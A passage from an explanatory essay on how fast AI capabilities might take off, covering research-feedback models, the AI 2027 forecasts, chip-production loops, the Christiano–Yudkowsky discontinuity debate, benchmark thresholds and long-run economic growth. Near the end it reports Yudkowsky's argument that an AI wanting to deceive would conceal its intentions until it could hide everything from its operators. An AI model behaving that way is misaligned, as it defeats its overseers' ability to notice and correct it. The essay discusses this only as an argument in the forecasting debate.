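If r stayed the same, the equation would fit infinitely many more doublings into less than two more months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r must eventually fall below 1, but their calculation doesn't include a limit or account for shortages of chips and data. It is more conservative than Forethought's simulation in one respect, because it has no initial speed-up. Starting eight times faster would shorten the 17 months to about two.

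A large initial speed-up is plausible because a developer could run so many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) per day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks given up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's computing power could support about 20 million AI researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. This estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models and that OpenAI would stop serving its customers. Even 2 million would be hundreds of times the number of researchers at a frontier company, which employs thousands.

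### Davidson's compute-centric model

These calculations start at full automation, while Davidson's 2023 takeoff model covers the years leading up to it. Its main quantity is *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Davidson estimated how much effective compute is needed to train AI that can automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, and how much more is needed for 100 percent. In the model, the length of takeoff depends on the size of this gap and how fast developers cross it.

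Suppose the gap is a factor of 10,000. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing the gap takes four years. If AI's help with research raises that growth to a hundredfold a year at the halfway point, crossing takes three years. In Davidson's model, AI gradually takes over tasks in both software and chip research, and investment rises too, so progress speeds up before any AI can do the whole job. With these assumptions, the model's median takeoff is about three years.

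The model's structure has held up better than its dates. With Davidson's 2023 settings, it predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and updating his model to reflect this moves AGI to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster growth in effective compute would make any given gap quicker to cross, though an earlier AGI date doesn't necessarily mean a shorter takeoff. The size of the gap is still a guess, which Davidson based partly on comparisons with the human brain. Newer models rely more on how AI performs in tests.

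### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a much faster takeoff. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and is vastly better than the best people at every cognitive task by the end of that year. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the team tried to make the main events as likely as possible but had to fill in many details that were individually unlikely.

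The length of the takeoff came from a separate forecast, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which sets out four milestones: a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher, an AI researcher far beyond that, and superintelligence. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need without AI's help and how much AI would speed them up. For example, if people would need five years for a step, a constant fivefold speed-up would cut it to one. In the forecast, each doubling of the speed-up took about 70 percent as long as the last, even though the supply of computing power didn't grow.

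AI 2027's median forecast is faster than most of Forethought's simulations, which gave roughly a 20 percent chance of a quicker explosion. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the forecast with a new model centred on *research taste*, or skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and interpreting results. The model estimates whether better taste leads to further improvements in taste fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With Lifland's median settings it doesn't, because if only taste improved, each doubling of the speed-up would take 20 percent longer than the last.

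The uncertainty around that median is large. The new model still gave a 38 percent chance of a takeoff as fast as AI 2027's median, because the taste loop was at least as strong as AI 2027's in 17 percent of simulations, and growing computing power and better coding also sped up the takeoff. Allowing for factors outside the model, Lifland estimated a 30 percent chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 60 percent chance within three years. The model gave 43 percent for three years. Lifland went higher mainly because AI might also automate chip research, chip production and much of the economy in that time.

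The expected start of the takeoff moved later and then earlier, while its expected length changed less. By the end of 2025, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder had slipped to the early 2030s. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, a figure later revised to 75 percent. At 65 percent, the scenario's one-year takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they had expected, and that Kokotajlo had moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

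Such dates are sensitive to how forecasters extend the trend in METR's time horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that changing only the setting for whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially could move automated coding from 2028 to 2049 in the AI Futures Project's model. The project later added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead describe in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Their forecasts became only slightly earlier.

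METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 had a much larger effect. METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

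Several simple extrapolations support an early date, with results between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The project also kept only those runs of its model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. That result deserves less weight than the extrapolations, because three months earlier even the project's most aggressive version of the model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4 percent chance. A model that underestimated the speed-up so badly may have the wrong structure, and selecting the few runs that matched wouldn't correct it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no strong conclusions. Most of the methods also depend on data from a single company, and METR's estimate of that company's acceleration was uncertain.

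### Chip design and chip production

If a software explosion stalls, AI could still improve the chips it runs on and make more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider three feedback loops in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a rough research note from Forethought. They estimate how likely each loop would be to sustain accelerating progress if AI did all the work without regulation or other human obstacles.

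| Feedback loop | What AI improves | Estimate of r | Chance of sustaining acceleration alone | Chance with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms and data | About 1.2 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Chip technology | The design of chips and the methods for making them | About 4, or lower if chips are near their limits | 65 percent | 75 percent |
| Chip production | The number of chips, by building factories and robots | Above 1 | 80 percent | 90 percent |

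The combined chances are higher because the loops reinforce each other. In the underlying model their r values add up, so two loops with an r of 0.6 each would together be enough for acceleration. But the estimates are correlated. For example, if extra computing power stopped making AI more intelligent, both chip loops would become weaker. If the three chances were independent, there would be about a 96 percent chance that at least one loop would work on its own. Davidson and colleagues give 90 percent for the three loops combined.

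The estimate of r for chip technology is high because each doubling of all the resources in chip research has recently produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. If human thought makes up 60 percent of those resources, r for research labour is about 3. Davidson and colleagues double this because better chips also let developers train more capable models, then lower it to about 4 because the easy improvements are running out. Experts who think today's chips are close to fundamental limits would lower it further, which helps explain why such a high estimate gets only a 65 percent chance.

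Unlike either kind of research, chip production can grow without new ideas. Software on fixed chips can improve only through ideas that nobody has used yet, but twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, chips and further robots, so output keeps growing exponentially even if technology doesn't improve. Any improvement in the robots then makes growth accelerate. Scarce materials would slow growth, but Davidson and colleagues note that innovation has so far more than made up for scarcity, and they expect a great deal of growth before the Earth's resources run out.

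The chip loops start slower because factories take years to build, whereas a developer can use better software almost immediately. But a slow loop can still overtake a fast one if its doublings speed up while the other's slow down. Suppose software first doubles in one month and each later doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before, while computing power first doubles in 12 months and each later doubling takes 13 percent less time. After a little over three years, both would be doubling about every seven months, and computing power would grow faster from then on.

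The loops would overlap. More chips would allow more experiments and raise the limit on what the best possible software could do, so they could restart a software explosion that had stalled. In AI 2027, robots start building large numbers of other robots in 2028, the year after the software explosion. A slower sequence is at least as plausible, since even a superintelligence would have to wait for construction and equipment deliveries.

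### Forecasts in late 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has recently come to expect a fast takeoff. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel writes that superintelligence seemed at least most of a decade away earlier in the year. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

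METR's findings contributed to the change, but Patel's main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By October 2026, an AI system had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, whereas an AI laboratory mostly wants to know what makes training work better. Patel argues that persistence and connecting known ideas could find much of this. One AI researcher told him that people could have invented the transformer two years sooner by combining ideas that were already known.

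The comparison makes automated AI research more plausible, but it is weaker evidence about how fast such research would go. A computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, but testing a training method takes more, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a larger one.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the software loop would go far enough. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, though in the conversation Erdil says 10 to 20 percent. This would require AI to become many orders of magnitude more efficient with roughly fixed supplies of chips and real-world data, and Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect that. In 2025, Erdil and Matthew Barnett had already questioned whether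 a software explosion could last beyond a single tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, whereas Forethought expects at least several such gains. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Kokotajlo, on the other side of the debate, gives the same event more than a 50 percent chance. Paul Christiano, once best known for arguing that takeoff would be slow, gives an estimate between the two, but for a shorter deadline. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

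Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Forethought's 57 percent assumes AI has already taken over research, while Erdil's 20 percent also accounts for the chance that this doesn't happen in time. Someone who saw a 40 percent chance of full automation before 2029, and a 50 percent chance of an explosion if it happened, would also arrive at 20 percent. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that even a 20 percent chance calls for a serious plan.

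Patel and Kokotajlo differ more over what would happen to AI's current weaknesses. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still maintains that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work. Kokotajlo expects automated research to remove such weaknesses fairly quickly, including AI's need for far more data than people require. If removing them requires long experience in the real world, the acceleration would at first be confined mostly to AI's skill at improving algorithms.

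## Would capabilities jump or climb steadily?

An intelligence explosion and a sudden jump in AI capabilities could each happen without the other. A jump, or *discontinuity*, takes AI far above its earlier trend for some reason other than AI improving AI, such as the discovery of a missing component. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats the two as separate questions, which allows four combinations. The table gives an invented example in which AI normally gains 14 points a year on a capability scale, a jump adds 100 points, and an explosion doubles the yearly gain every year.

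| Points gained | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Jump only | 14 | 14 | 114 | 14 | 14 |
| Explosion only | 14 | 28 | 56 | 112 | 224 |
| Jump, then explosion | 14 | 14 | 114 | 28 | 56 |

The explosion soon brings larger gains than the jump, but people could partly predict each year's gains from the year before. In the "jump only" case, they could not predict the third year from the first two. A jump would therefore leave developers and governments little chance to learn from slightly weaker systems, and would probably put whoever made it well ahead of everyone else.

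### Where a jump could come from

Capabilities would jump only if AI that fell slightly short of some threshold were much less capable than AI that reached it. The clearest case is when the other components don't work until the last one is added. The modellers' example is whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a brain as software. A project that was 99 percent complete would presumably have far less than 99 percent of a person's abilities, and it might have produced nothing useful. Language models are different because people found uses for them long before the models could do most jobs.

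An ordinary breakthrough could also cause a jump if few remain before high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The modellers assume for simplicity that all remaining breakthroughs are about the same size, so the last of two would cover half the distance to HLMI, and the last of 50 would cover 2 percent. They count three major paradigms in AI so far (hand-coded knowledge, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps thirty smaller breakthroughs. They would consider fewer than ten more of the smaller kind to be "few". These counts are rough because the modellers haven't settled on a definition of a breakthrough.

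The assumption of equal size is doubtful too. Gundlach and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that, at the scale of 2017, the transformer was about 77 times as efficient to train as older networks. If efficiency normally triples each year, that one idea provided about four years of progress. Even so, developers took years to turn the transformer into products that most people had heard of, so everyone else had time to notice.

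Even if deep learning needs no more breakthroughs, capabilities could still jump at a threshold in scale, where slightly more computing power produces a far more capable system. The usual argument for such a threshold is that human brains are larger than those of other apes but otherwise similar. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues in reply that if extra hardware brought unusually large gains, developers would have bought as much as they could long before AI reached human level. A sudden gain would require some reason they couldn't have achieved it earlier.

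The first HLMI could also overshoot human level. To replace a person, a machine must be good enough at every part of the job, so by the time it succeeds it may be far better than people at most parts. For example, self-driving cars safe enough for every road might be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become safer when they went on sale. AI Impacts points out that people can often use a machine's strengths before it can replace them, as drivers already do with computer navigation. This spreads out much of the gain, but not all of it, because some strengths, such as a computer's reaction speed, are little help to a human driver.

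*Hardware overhang* means that far more hardware is available than the first high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) needs. The HLMI's developer could then almost immediately run huge numbers of copies or run it very fast. An overhang makes a jump larger but doesn't cause one. For example, a new audio player can spread to millions of computers in a day without greatly improving the world's ability to play music, because those computers already had players that were only slightly worse.

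The same applies to AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's computing power could run about 20 million of them. If the previous model was 90 percent as productive and already used all that computing power, switching to the new model would raise output by only 11 percent. If the previous model couldn't do research at all, output would go from nothing to the work of 20 million researchers.

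### The argument from slightly worse versions

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) makes the best-known case against a jump. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so if many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as valuable, someone will build it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still transform the world, so extremely powerful AI should arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed a great deal.

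Competition for profit strengthens the argument. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could have spent half as much on a weaker system six months earlier and made enormous profits from it. Christiano regards this as only a strong tendency. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still saw about a one in three chance of a fast takeoff, which he judges by how quickly world output doubles.

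Yudkowsky agrees that there will be precursors but doubts that they will matter much. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he argues that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology may not have even 10 percent of the impact. As examples, he says that no company before Amazon had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His main evidence comes from evolution.

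### Humans and chimpanzees

Chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the "brain tech" of humans, in Yudkowsky's phrase, but far less than 10 percent of the effect on the world. Evolution had time to add only a modest number of genes between the two, but these were enough to produce a brain that could design nuclear power plants, even though it evolved for making hand axes and outwitting rivals. Astral Codex Ten notes that neuron numbers roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to spaceships.

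Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for millions of years. AI developers are looking for exactly such changes. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would soar once it set one up, but a company that cared about profit would have had one from the start. AI Impacts also questions whether the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in individual intelligence at all, since language lets people build on one another's discoveries.

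Yudkowsky accepts that AI may develop differently from human intelligence because developers want it to be useful. But he argues that human evolution still shows that a small design change can produce very general abilities, and that developers might come across such a change before less general AI has transformed the economy. His argument is a good reason not to rule out a jump, but it doesn't indicate how many useful intermediate systems developers would build first.

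In that exchange, Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of an AI general enough to matter greatly to the economy, yet too limited to build better AI or destroy the world. Developers have since built several. Claude is a partial example, since it writes most of Anthropic's code and helps to improve its successors but has not yet replaced the company's researchers. This fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's, though no AI has come close to doubling world output in four years.

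### Technologies that worked all at once

Yudkowsky's other examples include aeroplanes, nuclear reactors and DeepMind's AI systems. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 Flyer, but none that flew 80 percent slower. A nuclear reactor gives off little power until its chain reaction sustains itself. AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go, and AlphaFold 2 surprised researchers who predict the shapes of proteins, even though the first AlphaFold had already surprised them.

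The history of flight supports Yudkowsky less well than it seems to. The Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles per hour, and airspeed records then rose steadily. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated 2020) found only one jump in those records up to 1976 worth more than ten years of earlier progress, a 19-year jump in 1956. The first flight was a sudden event, but aeroplanes took much longer to become useful.

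Christiano thinks the jump in AI performance at Go came mainly from increased spending. Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss how DeepMind assigned a large team to a problem that individual programmers had previously worked on. If spending explains the jump, similar jumps should be rarer in fields where many companies already spend as much as they can.

Nuclear weapons are a harder case for Christiano. They released thousands of times as much energy for their weight as any earlier explosive, which AI Impacts counts as about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. Physicists had a specific reason to expect a threshold, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. The closest parallel in AI is the point where research by AI begins to sustain its own acceleration. Crossing that point would start an intelligence explosion but not necessarily cause a jump in capabilities, because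 in the standard model the pace of progress changes only gradually near the threshold.

### How rare were jumps in the past?

Because anyone can pick examples that suit them, AI Impacts collected data on 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. It measured each advance by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it arrived. Suppose a technology had been improving by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new invention now reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, or a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new result was well outside it.

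Ten events produced large, robust jumps:

- The Pyramid of Djoser
- The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship
- The first transatlantic telegraph cable
- The second transatlantic telegraph cable
- The first non-stop transatlantic flight
- The George Washington Bridge
- Nuclear weapons
- The Paris Gun, a German long-range gun of the First World War
- Intercontinental ballistic missiles
- A superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones

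At least one such jump occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 percent. That is a rough upper limit on how common they are, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimates the frequency at about 4 in 50, based on a separate list of 50 technologies. In the AI Impacts data, large, robust jumps occurred about once in a thousand years in the average trend, but they accounted for 14 percent of all progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) concludes that jumps are more common than the researchers first thought, but still not that common.

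The pattern of jumps offers some support for Christiano. Product features that were not the main goal, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more per trend, compared with 0.7 for other measures. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship and lost money for years. Nuclear weapons released far more energy per weight than earlier explosives, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion. Jumps may therefore be less common in what people are mainly trying to improve, though Grace lists this as a question for further study.

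Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump equal to ten or more years of progress. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, but that trend was based on just two earlier years of results.

A bigger problem is that AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress, and ten years brings modest progress in bridge-building but enormous progress in AI. OpenAI took less than four years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. An equally large improvement overnight would transform the field, yet it would be far too small for AI Impacts to count. The study is therefore good evidence against expecting a century of AI progress in one step, but much weaker evidence against a jump worth two or three years.

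### Do crowded fields miss large improvements?

Christiano's argument also assumes that companies and investors recognise valuable ideas early. Yudkowsky thinks they often don't. A laboratory might have an early version of a powerful system and see no reason to spend much on it until one result persuades the board to put $100 million into making it larger. The weaker version would have existed, as Christiano predicts, but nobody would have used it to change the world.

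Yudkowsky and Christiano also debate whether an industry can overlook a valuable secret. Christiano thinks this happens mostly in small fields. The more people have searched an area, the more work he expects a large improvement to take, and he considers this an "extremely strong regularity" in big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors. In 2021 he estimated spending on AI research at roughly $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions.

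Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, are a useful test because many well-funded companies were already competing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 6.6 points above the previous record. At 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning training, o1-mini arrived about ten months early. But the record had risen by only about 3 points a year since GPT-4, and at that rate o1-mini was two years early. Its score is uncertain by several points, so both estimates are rough.

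A crowded field had therefore missed something valuable, as Yudkowsky would expect. But the gain equaled at most a couple of years of progress, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that scored higher than o1-mini about four months later. The biggest change was in the rate of progress afterwards. Grace found the same pattern in other technologies. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 also jumped at the time of such a change.

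### The trend in capability measures

Since the first reasoning models, the highest score on the Epoch index has risen in a nearly straight line at 14 points a year. Between January 2025 and June 2026, no new record beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at that rate.

The records then started to come faster. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, against a previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. The record in June had been about 162, so the frontier had gained 12 points in five months, twice what the trend predicted. That put Fable 5.2 roughly five months ahead of the trend, which is a clear but small break. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it. With two companies improving so quickly and AI doing a growing share of their research, general acceleration is a more natural explanation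 than a secret discovery at one of them.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, has followed a similar path. METR's original 2025 analysis found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since 2023 it has doubled faster, every 131 days, which makes it about seven times as long each year. The Epoch index closely matches this trend. It rises 14 points a year, and five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, which implies a doubling every 130 days. The agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent evidence of a smooth trend because both measures track many of the same models.

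Both measures could miss a jump at the frontier. METR considers its results unreliable above 16 hours, so it couldn't easily distinguish a model with a two-day horizon from one with a two-month horizon. The Epoch index combines many tests, so a sudden gain in one important ability could have little effect on the total.

### Sudden success on a smooth trend

Scores on single tests have risen much more abruptly. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, the hardest of which are in tier 4. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved less than 10 percent of the tier 4 problems, GPT-5.5 about 75 percent and Claude Fable 5 about 88 percent. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026.

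Over those six and a half months, Anthropic's best score on the Epoch index rose from 150 to 162.5. That was fast, but much less dramatic than going from 10 to 88 percent. The difference comes from the shape of the curve that connects ability to success. A model rarely solves problems that are far too hard for it and almost always solves problems that are far too easy, so nearly all the change happens in between. Fitting a standard S-shaped curve to the scores of Opus 4.5 and Fable 5 gives:

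| Score on the Epoch index | 144 | 147 | 150 | 153 | 156 | 159 | 162 | 165 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of problems solved | 1.5% | 4% | 10% | 23% | 45% | 69% | 86% | 94% |

A three-point gain on the index adds only 2 or 3 percentage points at the bottom of the curve but 24 near the middle. GPT-5.5 scored about 159 on the index, and its actual result of 75 percent is fairly close to the curve.

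Tasks with many steps have an even sharper transition. Suppose that breaking into a computer network takes 30 steps, a single mistake ends the attempt, and each new model makes half as many mistakes as the last:

| Chance of failing a step | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing all 30 | 0.1% | 4% | 21% | 47% | 69% |

A test that recorded only complete break-ins would barely show the first improvement, even though the model's reliability rose as much as it did in later improvements. Real attackers can retry after many kinds of mistake, but success still comes more suddenly when an attack requires a long chain of steps.

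The UK AI Security Institute has seen an abrupt change in how well models break into its simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into a small, weakly defended one. In December, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest network in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The test was easier than intended because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are 8 points apart on the Epoch index, which is about seven months of progress at the usual rate.

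Mathematical research also has a strict pass mark, because an almost complete proof does not settle a problem. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on one day. By early December, AI had also proved the Riemann hypothesis and settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. Releasing so many results together made progress look more sudden than it must have been inside OpenAI. Models had already improved rapidly on FrontierMath, and by the summer both an OpenAI model and Claude Mythos had solved a long-standing problem posed by Paul Erdős. Slightly worse models did come first, as Christiano's argument predicts, but only by months.

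In paid freelance work, AI is still near the bottom of the curve. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026, achieved by Claude Fable 5. That was almost double the 8.3 percent of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released less than two weeks earlier. If the S-shaped curve applies here too, the fastest gains are still to come. But GPT-5.5's rate was only 6.3 percent, even though it scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on the Epoch index, so the Epoch index is only a rough guide to any one kind of work.

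Grace describes the same effect in two of the historical jumps. Aeroplanes improved steadily in speed and range, but their speed had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. By 1919 they were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the record jumped on the first non-stop flight. A ballistic missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do so was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted this. AI forecasters have a harder task, since they usually don't know what index score a model needs to pass a particular mark.

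AI Impacts argues that thresholds should have less effect on economic value. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets reach 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed as early as possible, so the first such gun would cost far more than earlier ones, and the gain per dollar would be much smaller than a hundredfold. The argument works only if people anticipate the threshold. It also doesn't apply when one general-purpose model happens to cross many thresholds at once, since nobody has to pay separately for each.

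An AI's behaviour might also change suddenly even if its abilities improved smoothly. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to hide only 95 percent of what it was doing would wait, because it would expect its operators to catch it, but would act once it could hide everything. Until then, its operators would see no sign of its intentions. This argument applies only to AIs that want to deceive their operators, and only if none of them makes a clumsy attempt first.

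### Gaps between generations

Outsiders see finished models, not the weekly improvements inside a laboratory, so long gaps between models can make fast progress look like a series of jumps. If a company's models improve by 14 points a year and it releases one every six months, each is 7 points better than the last. If AI speeds up the company's research fourfold and the schedule stays the same, each new model is 28 points better, which is more than the difference between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5, two models 21 months apart. If the company also shortened its generation time, the time one full turn of the feedback loop takes, and released a model every six weeks, the steps would shrink to about 6.5 points.

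Unreleased models can show whether an apparent jump is part of an acceleration, as Anthropic's did for the one at Mythos Preview. Partly trained models and smaller versions could provide similar evidence. Outsiders usually don't have access to any of these models.

Christiano himself says a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people were unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds (Yudkowsky and Christiano). AI would have kept improving meanwhile, so the feedback loop would start at a strength it would otherwise have reached gradually. Suddenly ending a long ban on automated research could have this effect.

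## What does the history of economic growth suggest about the next doubling time?

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. A doubling took roughly 900 years under farming and more than 200,000 years before that, so today's growth is normal only by the standards of the last century or so. Several economists have used this long record to ask whether growth could speed up again, without assuming anything about AI. They disagree about whether past growth rose in a few separate steps or in one long acceleration, and the predicted length of the next doubling depends heavily on which is right.

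### Hanson's growth stages

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides the last two million years into foraging, farming and industry, each with its own constant doubling time. In Hanson's preferred version, output doubles every 224,000 years under foraging, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The world economy has never sustained growth that fast. It would reach that pace only once the transition from farming to industry was complete, and in this version the industrial economy overtakes the farming economy only in 2020.

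The farming economy therefore grew about 246 times as fast as the foraging economy, and the industrial economy about 144 times as fast as the farming economy. If the next stage brings a similar speed-up, the doubling time would fall from industry's 6.3 years to 1.3 weeks (a 246-fold speed-up) or 2.3 weeks (a 144-fold speed-up). Hanson adds a third comparison, with the growth of the largest animal brains before humans, and gets 2.1 weeks. But brain size isn't economic output, so only two of the three transitions are economic.

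Hanson calls this a "remarkably precise estimate", but the precision comes from having so few cases. The estimate also depends on industrial output doubling every 6.3 years. A simpler version, which adds the stages together, fits the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7) but has industrial output doubling every 15 years. The table repeats the calculation for both versions. The last column treats the two speed-ups as random draws from one bell curve on a logarithmic scale and uses the standard formula to predict a third.

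| Industrial doubling time | Next doubling time, if the speed-up matches foraging to farming | Next doubling time, if it matches farming to industry | 90 percent range for the next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years | 1.3 weeks | 2.3 weeks | 16 hours to 7.5 months |
| 15 years | 2.9 weeks | 3 months | 14 minutes to 550 years |

The second range is so wide that it includes a large slowdown. The table also leaves out a complication in the simpler version, an extra stage between farming and industry with a doubling time of 58 years. Counting that as a separate stage, Hanson gets next doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a message announcing the work, gave a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson says the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days, which is a fairer description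 of the evidence than "remarkably precise".

The version that predicts a doubling time of weeks has also been less accurate. When fitted only to data up to 1900, it predicts that output would grow 22-fold by 2000. The simpler version predicts 35-fold growth, and the actual figure was 37-fold. The less accurate version also implies that output should have doubled in about 13 years in the early twenty-first century, but it took 19.

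The start date of the next growth stage is even less certain. If the industrial stage brings as much growth as farming or foraging did, the next stage should have started in 1976 or 1996. Counting the growth differently gives 2067 or 2075.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains the acceleration without separate stages. The argument has two steps:

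1. An invention costs the same to make however many people go on to use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people improve technology twice as fast.
2. For most of history, better technology let the land feed more people, and the population grew until incomes were back near subsistence.

Technology grows at the rate gp, where p is the population and g is each person's research productivity. Population then grows at the rate gp/(1−α), where 1−α is land's share of output. This rate is proportional to population, so each doubling of population takes half as long as the last.

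In Kremer's figures, larger populations broadly grow faster. The world had about 170 million people in AD 1, growing by 0.06 percent a year, and 3 billion in 1960, growing by 2 percent. The fit is poor in places, though. In 4000 BC, the population was only 7 million but was growing slightly faster than in AD 1. Comparing regions that had no contact with one another gives better evidence, because it tests the mechanism itself, while many different mechanisms could produce a rising curve. Kremer found that regions with more people to begin with had faster technological change and population growth.

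Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the same idea to world output since 10,000 BC and allowed for random shocks such as plagues. Apart from the shocks and a small allowance for decay, the growth rate is sY^B, where Y is output and s is a constant. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 2031 to 2063.

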